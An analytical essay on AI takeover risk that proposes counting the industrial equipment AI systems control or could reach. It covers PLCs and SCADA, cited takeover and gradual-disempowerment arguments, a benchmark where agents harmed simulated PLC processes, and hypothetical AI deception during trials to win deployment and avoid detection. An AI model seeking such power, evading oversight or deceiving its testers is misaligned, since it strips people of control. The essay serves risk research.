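# Measuring how much physical infrastructure AI systems can control, as an indicator of takeover risk

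## Industrial control systems, AI agents and takeover scenarios

Industrial control systems are computers that run physical processes. They open valves, start pumps, switch circuit breakers and set motor speeds in power stations, waterworks, railways and factories, mostly without anyone watching the individual commands. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. Some researchers worry that AI systems could one day gain power that people cannot take back, which raises the question of whether growth in AI's share of industrial control is evidence about that risk.

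If AI systems ran a tenth of a country's power supply, we could infer little about takeover risk from that share alone. One program might send schedules to every large battery in the country, or a few hundred separate programs might each adjust the fuel mix in one boiler and be able to do nothing else. The plants' staff might be able to switch the software off in an afternoon, or the last people who knew how to run the plants by hand might have retired. The share also excludes equipment that AI systems do not run today but could get into.

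### From the sensor to the pump

Suppose a pump fills a water tank on a hill above a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water's depth and sends the reading to a controller, which an engineer has programmed to start the pump below 3 metres and stop it above 5 metres. If the reading is 2.9 metres, the controller signals the pump's motor to start. The pump moves water up to the tank, and the sensor soon sends a slightly higher reading. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical change. Valves and circuit breakers are also actuators.

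The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its repeating cycle, in which the PLC reads its inputs, works through its logic and sends new commands, and the process responds with the inputs for the next round. Cycle times for such loops range from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. This is closed-loop control, meaning that the output goes to the equipment without a person approving each step. It takes no special intelligence, and a household thermostat does the same. The alternatives in NIST's guide are open-loop control, where settings fixed in advance determine the output, and manual mode, where people do everything. Operational technology covers all the computers, networks and devices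 that monitor and run physical processes.

A single tank needs little more than its PLC, but a water company with sixty tanks across a county uses supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to manage them together. The software collects readings from the sites, displays them to operators in a control room, and sends commands back. In one of NIST's examples, it collects data from each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or every 60 seconds, and the larger systems cover hundreds of remote stations. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), from the US government's audit office, GAO, describes how water utility staff can use SCADA to monitor well levels and tank pressure remotely, run the pumps, check the chlorine and adjust the chemicals.

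An operator in the control room can control the pumps indirectly by changing a set point, the target that the PLC works towards. If the operator raises the lower limit from 3 metres to 4, the PLC switches the pump to match. How much an AI system can control therefore depends a great deal on its place in this hierarchy. A learned program inside one PLC can affect one pump, while a program allowed to change set points in the control room can affect every pump in the county, even if the PLCs contain no AI.

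Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. NIST describes these systems as typical of chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes. For the tank, a simple version would be a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the tank is full, whatever the PLC commands, so an AI system with full control of the PLC still could not overfill it. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer designs let the two exchange information, and a few vendors put both in a single device, so an outsider can no longer assume they are separate and has to check each plant.

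### How isolated plants became networked

Early OT was isolated. It ran on specialised hardware with each manufacturer's own protocols, and anyone who wanted to interfere with the tank generally had to go to the site. By 2004 this was changing. GAO found that companies were replacing their proprietary systems with Windows, Unix-like operating systems and ordinary internet protocols, which were cheaper and worked better. Companies were also connecting their control networks to their office networks so that managers could see live production figures and engineers could adjust the process from another building. The office networks often had links to business partners and the internet, which created a path from the internet through office computers to the pump.

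Remote maintenance opened another path into control systems. GAO found that organisations often left dial-up modems running so that technicians could diagnose faults remotely. Remote maintenance has since become more common. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced with agencies in six other countries, lists outside vendors and remote access among the main reasons OT is harder to defend, and describes OT as "more interconnected than ever".

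Moving to cloud services can further connect industrial control systems to outside networks. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Releases Cloud SCADA Security Guidance*, operators have been considering whether to move their SCADA software to the cloud entirely, use the cloud as a standby, or combine cloud and local hosting. Some sensors and machines also have their own internet connections, and engineers call these the industrial internet of things. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. Installing such a device may give outsiders a new way into a plant's systems.

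These weaknesses matter more because owners replace industrial equipment less often than laptops. NIST gives the usual life of office computing equipment as three to five years and that of operational technology (OT) as 10 to 15 years, "sometimes longer". Fixing old weaknesses is also slow. An office computer can install a security update and restart overnight. In a plant, the vendor and the owner must both test the update first, and the owner has to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead. Some equipment runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes, and some has too little memory to add encryption. NCSC adds that owners sometimes knowingly leave a device unpatched because they cannot accept the interruption.

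As a result, equipment whose designers never expected outsiders to reach it now sits on networks that outsiders can sometimes reach. Well-run plants limit this access by putting firewalls, one-way gateways and separate passwords between their offices and their machinery. But intruders have used industrial controllers to cause physical effects before, in the Stuxnet attack among others.

### Learned controllers and AI agents

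In a plant, "AI" can mean two quite different things. One is a narrow learned controller, a program trained on data from a single machine or process. It turns a fixed set of readings into a fixed set of outputs. For the water tank, it might learn when the town uses the most water and run the pump while electricity is cheap. It can only set the pump, and nobody could ask it to do anything else. Related small models already run on some modern PLCs, and CISA lists load balancing and detecting abnormal readings among their uses.

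The other is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that it uses to take a series of actions towards a goal. The model picks an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a link to the SCADA software. An agent that plans maintenance could also change a set point if it had the right tool, even at a plant its developers had never heard of. This generality makes agents matter far more for takeover risk than a pump optimiser does.

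*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed US government and research reports on energy, water and finance and found no explicit example of generative AI, which includes language models, in operational technology. In December 2025, CISA and its partners still described roughly the same separation, with predictive models used on the plant floor and language models used in offices, typically on data exported from the plant. They advised owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

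AI agents are being developed both to operate industrial systems and to program them. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents a research design in which a manager agent turns a user's request into a plan, and operator agents carry it out by issuing commands to a running production process. Siemens launched a commercial product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, in April 2026. According to the company's announcement, as relayed by the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics (2026), the agent plans automation projects, writes the control software and configures the system. This kind of influence is more indirect, because the software an agent writes may control a pump for fifteen years even if the agent never sends the pump a command.

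### Takeover scenarios and risk indicators

A takeover scenario is a sequence of events in which AI systems gain power that people can no longer take back. A regional blackout caused by an AI system would be a disaster, but it would not count as a takeover if engineers restored the electricity within a week.

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is broader and vaguer than "takeover". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares published definitions and finds that they disagree on whether the loss is permanent. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, loss of control leaves "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply permanence. The paper grades scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning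 how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A takeover would rank near the top for persistence, but it need not involve human extinction, which is how the paper defines its worst category.

Much of the discussion of takeover scenarios concerns the capabilities AI systems would need. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Stix and colleagues instead look at a system's surroundings, because they think its capabilities and tendencies are still too poorly understood to build on. They ask where people have deployed the system, what it could act on there, and what it has permission to do. The amount of physical equipment within the system's reach is also a fact about its surroundings, and has the advantage that it might be possible to count.

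A count can serve as a risk indicator only if people can observe it, it changes before the harm occurs, and it can be compared over time. The height of a river upstream of a town is a good indicator of flooding because anyone can read the gauge, the river rises hours before the streets flood, and readings from different years are comparable as long as nobody has moved the gauge.

At present it would be hard to tell whether AI systems controlled a tenth of the power supply. Crichton and colleagues found that official reports often failed to specify what type of AI an operator was using, and that nobody knew how many of the thousands of organisations in these sectors used AI at all. Comparing figures over time would also require a consistent definition, since counting only agents one year and every learned controller the next would show a surge that never happened. The hardest condition to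 meet is that the figure should rise before harm occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers some support here, because it predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, which would leave time to notice and intervene. If loss of control comes suddenly, a figure that rises by a percentage point a year will be of little use. The figure could also rise without any increase in takeover risk, for example if thousands of utilities bought harmless pump optimisers.

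### Granted and obtainable control

Granted control is authority over equipment that an owner has deliberately given to an AI system. An AI system may also have other equipment within its reach, but only equipment under granted control appears in purchasing records. Procter & Gamble, working with Siemens, has installed hundreds of industrial computers beside the PLCs in its factories, where AI models close the control loop in real time and can, for example, detect an underperforming nozzle. According to the OEM Magazine article *Siemens: AI Must Earn Its Place on the Control Layer*, an extra layer of software gives temporary write access to the equipment to only one AI at a time. In principle, Procter & Gamble could already list these arrangements.

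Obtainable control is control that nobody has given to an AI system but that it could acquire through weak security. Zhou and colleagues tested agents built on five families of language models against four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), each running a simulated physical process. The agents caused a lasting harmful change in the process in 75 of 240 runs. This shows that an agent with a network connection to a PLC can sometimes work out unfamiliar equipment on its own. Because the agents started with that connection, the result doesn't measure how often they could break into a working plant from outside.

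Stix and colleagues combine granted and obtainable control into a single condition they call a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough access to cause a loss of control. It is better to measure the two separately because they change for different reasons. Granted control grows as owners buy and install equipment, which takes months or years and leaves paperwork. Obtainable control can jump the day a developer releases a more capable model, without any new equipment, and it can fall when a utility replaces an old controller.

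## Why physical control matters to the takeover argument

A count of the equipment that AI systems control, or could get control of, is useful as a warning only if physical control has something to do with takeover. It isn't obvious that it does. An AI system might gain influence by earning money, winning arguments or advising ministers, without ever opening a valve. The case for counting equipment needs four premises:

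1. Lasting power requires control of material conditions, such as electricity, computing hardware and supplies.
2. Automated equipment is easier for an AI system to use than equipment that needs human labour.
3. People can measure how much automated equipment there is.
4. The amount grows before the danger does.

If all four premises hold, AI systems could not take over without first being able to control a good deal of machinery, and people watching that machinery accumulate would have time to react. The premise that this machinery can be measured is a practical one and depends on what owners and regulators record. The other three are claims about how a takeover would work, and all are open to objections.

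### Servers, power and spare parts

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists eleven factors that would affect whether a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could gain and keep power. They include hacking, money, secrecy, computing hardware and automated infrastructure, such as factories, laboratories, vehicles and electrical grids. He writes that automated infrastructure "seems much easier" for such a system to control than infrastructure that depends on human labour.

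A pump wired to a programmable logic controller starts when the controller receives the right command, whoever sent it, while a hand-cranked pump needs a person to turn it, and that person may ask why. Carlsmith offers no data for the premise, and he qualifies it with "other things equal", which excludes many real cases. For example, an automated chemical plant with a separate safety system may be harder to misuse than a warehouse whose workers do whatever the scheduling software tells them.

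He also thinks some equipment would matter much more than the rest, especially general-purpose robots and fast, flexible manufacturing, because an AI system that controlled them would have many more options for what to build next. A simple count would not distinguish a thousand such robots from a thousand pump optimisers.

Even an argument about AI systems with no bodies supports the premise that lasting power needs a material basis. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from an AI system that can do anything a person could do by working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky assumes that training this system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operations used in training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. This means the computers that trained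 the system could run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies. Karnofsky argues that if they coordinated against humanity, they could win without being any cleverer than people.

The headcount depends on its inputs, such as the cost of running a copy. If that cost were ten times higher, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems are hostile and coordinated. He accepts that they would face a real difficulty if people tried to unplug the servers, since people who noticed a revolt could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and factories. So even this argument depends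 on buildings, electricity and machinery.

He expects companies to put AI systems in charge of large numbers of cars and robots, but writes that this "isn't strictly necessary" for the situation to be dangerous. Even in a world that had deployed very few AI systems, one that got loose could make money, find human helpers and rent computers. If he is right, a low count of AI-controlled equipment would not show that people were safe.

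Some of the sceptics also think power is important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the concern should be power rather than intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and want to prevent a loss of control by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They say people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on this and hope instead to make powerful systems safe. Measuring how much equipment AI systems can operate would inform both camps, because it concerns the step from capability to power.

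Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Karnofsky about who would win a contest between AI systems and people, because they doubt that AI systems will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Carlsmith, who is more worried than they are, also notes that beating the best individual workers is different from beating the best human organisations with the best technology, including AI systems that work as intended. Karnofsky replies that the balance of power fails if the defenders' AI systems side with the attackers. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems from different companies would cooperate against people, and we can't determine that by counting equipment.

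According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists several things AI would have to get much better at, including gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

### Disruption and self-sufficiency

Disruption is the power to stop or damage a physical service. Self-sufficiency is the power to run, repair and supply physical systems without human labour. People discussing AI and infrastructure often conflate the two, although an AI system could have a lot of one and none of the other.

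A 2025 study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI system, though not impossible. Michael Vermeer describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

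The system would have to meet four requirements, and the team thought an attempt would fail if any were missing. It would need extinction as an objective. It would need control over the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough to succeed. And it would have to keep operating without people to support it, because society would begin to collapse well before the last survivors died.

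Only two of these requirements, control of physical systems and survival without people, have much to do with equipment. An AI system that controlled physical systems but could not survive without people could still do terrible harm. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the study as finding that AI could cause "considerable devastation" if it aimed to do so and had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

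Suppose some AI systems could switch off a country's electricity. They could use the threat to get things they wanted, but their own servers would depend on the same grid, so they would shut themselves down too if they carried out the threat in full and the power stayed off. Backup generators need fuel, which somebody has to deliver. Even with a secure power supply, fans, disks and chips wear out, and the factories that make new chips cost billions of dollars and need chemicals, spare parts and skilled staff. AI systems in this position would still need people to keep them running.

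This doesn't make a takeover impossible. RAND was studying extinction, which would leave an AI system without human workers. A takeover requires only that people cannot get their power back, and human rulers have often kept power for generations while depending on the labour of the people they ruled. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to the study on related grounds, arguing that people would probably never regain control once they had lost it, so an AI system would not need to act quickly. It could presumably keep its human workforce until it had built a replacement.

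Dependence on human workers does give those workers some leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the worst regimes in history relied on human participation, which left people with some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Engineers who maintain data centres could strike if they could organise and were willing to bear the consequences. They would lose this leverage as machines became able to do their jobs.

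As robots take over the repair of infrastructure, people could lose the ability to do it themselves. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that if robots had taken over much of this work, there might be too few people trained to make repairs after a large attack. For example, a robot that can replace a failed transformer makes AI systems less dependent on people, and over the years it may also leave fewer people who know how to do the job.

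Disruption and self-sufficiency call for different measures. The potential for disruption rises with every switch and valve an AI system can reach. Self-sufficiency depends on the whole supply chain, from mines and refineries to technicians with the right spare parts, and one missing link can be enough to keep AI systems dependent on people. For example, a country could automate nearly all of its power stations and still need a few hundred specialists to keep them running. Counting automated power stations would then indicate a large potential for disruption but almost nothing about self-sufficiency.

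### Acting through people

An AI system that cannot do physical work itself may be able to get people to do it. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways a misaligned system could obtain human labour, and Karnofsky gives human allies a large role in setting up the headquarters. If people will do the physical work, two of the premises are weaker: an AI system may have less need to control machinery itself, and automated equipment has less of an advantage over staffed equipment.

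AI systems have already started to hire people. The clearest documented case is RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise physical jobs and pay people to do them. It opened in February 2026, and by the middle of that month more than 518,000 people had signed up, according to WIRED figures cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports over 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

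The beer delivery shows that an agent can notice a physical shortage and pay a stranger to fix it. The site's totals show much less, because they count sign-ups and advertisements rather than active workers and finished jobs. *Rent-a-Human*, another article by Landes, reported that in the site's early days it claimed over 70,000 registered people, while researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 offer to collect a parcel from the post office had attracted 30 applicants, but the job was still not done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

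RentAHuman has since become more ambitious. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) mentions last-mile deliveries and in-person checks among the tasks on offer. The company says on the website of its investor Y Combinator that its live deployments include an AI-managed laundromat, which it is using to learn how agents hire workers, coordinate them and recover from failures. These are the company's own claims, and a laundromat is much simpler to run than a power station. Still, running one takes repeated work from several people, which is closer to what a takeover would need than a single delivery.

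A count of machines would miss nearly all of this. The laundromat's washing machines may have no connection to any AI system, even though an AI system decides when somebody loads them. The count would also miss cases where an AI system recommends an action and an employee carries it out. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who have to approve every decision an AI system makes often end up approving them without real review. An operator who clicks "accept" four hundred times a shift formally approves each setting, but the AI system is in effect choosing the settings.

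The usual reply is that people, unlike valves, can refuse, notice that something is wrong and report it, so each extra worker is another possible witness. An AI system that wanted to keep a regional grid running this way would need thousands of skilled people to keep coming to work for years, and Carlsmith notes that activities on that scale are hard to keep secret. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

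I find the part of the reply about scale more convincing than the part about persuasion.

Someone who delivers a parcel for $75 isn't acting against their own interests, as far as they can tell. A courier can refuse a job they recognise as harmful, but a harmful project may consist of many ordinary jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about AI models, which cannot tell whether a persuasive email they are drafting is for marketing or fraud because the task doesn't reveal its purpose.

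An AI system could plausibly use human labour for small or occasional jobs, but much less plausibly to run an economy in secret. Doing so openly would be easier, if people worked for AI systems because the pay was good and nobody saw a reason to object. A count of the machines that AI systems control would therefore need to be paired with a count of the people who take instructions from them.

### Whether the equipment comes before the danger

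A sudden gain in capability could create the danger before the indicator gave any warning. Vermeer and colleagues write that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In their example, the robots would already have spent years doing harmless work in homes, streets and warehouses. The update might increase the number that a hostile system could use from almost none to millions, without any change in the total number of robots.

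Whether this defeats the indicator depends on which equipment it includes. A count of equipment that AI systems already run would give no warning, but a count of everything software could operate remotely would have been rising all along, because somebody had to build and install each machine. This broader count is already large, though, and doesn't indicate when a capable enough system will arrive. It would have to be combined with tests of what AI agents can do with unfamiliar equipment.

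Carlsmith calls a jump in AI capability "fast" if it takes little time, and "discontinuous" if it happens much faster than past trends would have predicted. A fast but continuous rise would leave people little time, but unlike a discontinuous one, it could be foreseen by extrapolating the trend. He thinks serious risks could arise without either kind of jump.

AI systems might also develop much better ways of making things and build what they needed without taking over existing plants. The number of power stations and factories under AI control could then stay flat while the danger grew. Carlsmith thinks this route would be slow, because some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that large-scale development and manufacturing would be hard to hide. These constraints make a surprise less likely, but someone would have to be checking construction permits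 and machinery orders, where the evidence would appear.

A counterargument to both objections is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this largely to safety concerns, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to predict sepsis from doctors' own diagnoses.

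Physical machinery also slows the adoption of new technology. A game-playing program can practise against itself millions of times in a few hours, but a self-driving car has to learn on roads with people on them, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little beyond the last. The process took more than two decades. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity too. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and the gains in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

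If power and water companies behave the same way, control will pass to AI systems over decades, leaving plenty of time to observe the change. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate of new AI applications "a key metric to track", since rapid adoption is one thing that could make regulation come too late. They also expect an AI system to prove itself in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions.

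Carlsmith is less reassured by such trials, because a system that wanted to be deployed would have good reason to behave well during them. The better it performed, the harder it would be for a company to reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. The reply essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to play down how much change AI will bring.

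The evidence for slow adoption is good, but it covers only granted control. A utility's caution about letting an AI system adjust its pumps does not slow an agent that gets in through a badly protected connection. The fourth premise is therefore much better supported for granted control than for obtainable control.

Counting the equipment that AI systems have been given control of has an advantage over waiting for them to misbehave, because the count doesn't depend on how well they behave and would still be informative if incidents stopped. Carlsmith expects early, clumsy attempts to seize power to serve as "warning shots", and expects fewer of them as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. A drop in incidents could therefore mean either that AI systems had become safer or that they had become more careful to avoid detection.

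### Handing over control willingly

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to permanent human disempowerment that, unlike the scenarios above, needs no coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. In their account, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If machines did the work, workers would lose most of their income, and companies and states would have less reason to care what people wanted.

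Competition pushes companies to hand control to AI systems. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that lets AI systems decide, and may eventually go out of business. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes the handover more likely. An electricity company that expects to automate its control room in ten years has little reason to train new operators now, and by the time the software is ready, it may have too few operators to do without it.

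Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they lose their say over where the economy is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because the economy no longer maintains infrastructure they need to survive. For example, the waterworks would fall into disrepair because nobody with money had a use for it, without any AI system attacking it.

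A count of AI-controlled equipment is better suited to tracking a gradual loss of control than a sudden takeover, because the gradual transfer of control is part of the harm and leaves records such as contracts and purchase orders. But the count would be hard to interpret. Each purchase would make sense by itself, services might improve for years, and a rising count could reflect either a well-run modernisation or the early stages of disempowerment. To tell them apart, one would also have to know whether people could still take the equipment back and still had the skills to run it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and it would be a mistake to expect one threshold to work for both.

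Other researchers doubt that people would give up control so quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies have strikes, elections, panics and bans. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of these objections and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that might otherwise restrain them.

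Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to extend today's adoption curve in a straight line to a date of no return. It is a weaker reason to ignore the curve, because people usually need something specific to resist, and a published figure could give them that. He notes that predictions can change what they predict, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a sound bank. If news that AI systems ran a third of the country's water supply led voters to demand manual controls, the figure might stop rising and the takeover might never happen. It would then be hard to tell whether the warning had been right.

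## What counts as an AI system controlling equipment

A claim that AI systems run a third of a country's water supply would mean little unless "run" were defined. One water company's AI system might display a pump schedule that operators can ignore, while another's sends the same schedule straight to the pumps. Both could appear in purchasing records as AI pump control.

### From advice to control

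Three questions separate these arrangements. Does the AI system's output reach an actuator? Can a person stop it in time? Who sets the limits within which it acts? The answers give a scale of authority:

1. Advice only: the system makes a suggestion, and a person carries it out or ignores it.
2. Action after approval: the system prepares a command and sends it once a person agrees.
3. Action within fixed limits: the system sends commands without asking, inside a range that only people can change.
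4. Action with power to change the limits: the system can widen its own range, rewrite the control logic or switch off checks.

Closed-loop control includes both systems that act within fixed limits and systems that can change those limits. For the hilltop water tank, the first kind could run the pump in any way that kept the water between 3 and 5 metres. The second kind could raise the upper limit to 6 metres.

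Whether a person can stop the system in time depends partly on how fast the equipment acts. A large tank fills slowly, so an operator who notices a mistake can switch off the pump before it overflows. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so the operator can only close it again afterwards. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on governing AI in critical infrastructure, accepts a high degree of autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. Where they can't, a stop button adds little and the limits are the main protection.

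*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. The limits on what the agent can do need a separate question because they determine how much can go wrong before anyone uses the switch.

The scale measures permission rather than ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. An agent that could run a refinery but is only allowed to advise has no granted control over the refinery.

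### When approval means little

If an AI system's operators approve everything without looking, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would rate the system as more autonomous than its written policy suggests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that operators are careless, though. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are dangerous. An operator who catches all 20 and approves the rest has an approval rate of 98 percent. A bored operator who rejects 20 at random has the same rate but catches, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous suggestions. To tell the two operators apart, someone has to know which suggestions were dangerous, for example by planting some.

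Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

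Control-room operators might do better, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of the requests with an automated check. But the article's figure for whole plans is more hopeful, since users reject 39 percent of those the agent presents for approval. A plant might get more careful scrutiny by asking an operator to approve one schedule for the day than by asking about every valve movement.

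Studies of experts disagree about the severity of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies that gave experts realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9 percent of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 9 percent of the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

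*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts too and that training alone doesn't prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work.

Approval by a skilled operator can therefore be a real check, but this needs to be shown with evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted errors that the software blocks before they have any effect. If a plant has no such evidence, it would be safer to count its AI system as acting within fixed limits.

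### Five hard cases

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the energy savings without the manual work. By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and sends back the best ones.

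The system acts within fixed limits. The operators wrote the safety limits, the data centre's control system checks each instruction against a second set, and the operators can return to conventional automation at any time. DeepMind kept the limits narrow at first and planned to widen them as the technology matured. Widening them would give the system more authority without changing the number of data centres it controls, so an inventory needs to record the limits as well as the sites. The operators' complaint also suggests that an advisory arrangement may not last, because people who find good advice tedious to carry out have a reason to hand over the job.

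A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, made the same change. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional automation couldn't manage two of the valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. The industrial control company Yokogawa trained a controller by trial and error in a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. At one suggestion every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,000.

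The plant then let the controller set the valves itself. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with basically no human intervention. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the owner, now called ENEOS Materials, had agreed in 2023 to adopt it officially after almost a year of further operation. It has now run for more than four years. It controls two valves within limits that engineers set, and the plant's existing alarms and safety systems remain active.

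Operators can stop the controller and return to ordinary operation, but at first some were unsure whether they should. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask if it was OK to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. A stop button is less useful if people feel they need permission to press it, so it matters who may stop a system without asking.

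A language-model agent that writes PLC code, such as Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent, is harder to classify because its influence is indirect. The agent checks its own work before presenting it to an engineer for review, according to *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026). If the engineer installs the code, this counts as action after approval, but a single approval can cover years of commands. The engineer can reject the code before installing it or replace it later, but switching off the agent would not affect a program that is already running.

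Siemens says more than 100 companies in 19 countries use the agent, and it can now turn a plain-language description of a machine into a structured project in minutes. Experienced teams spend days on that step. Engineers will presumably have more code to review as a result. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out that a record of someone accepting work doesn't show that the work is correct.

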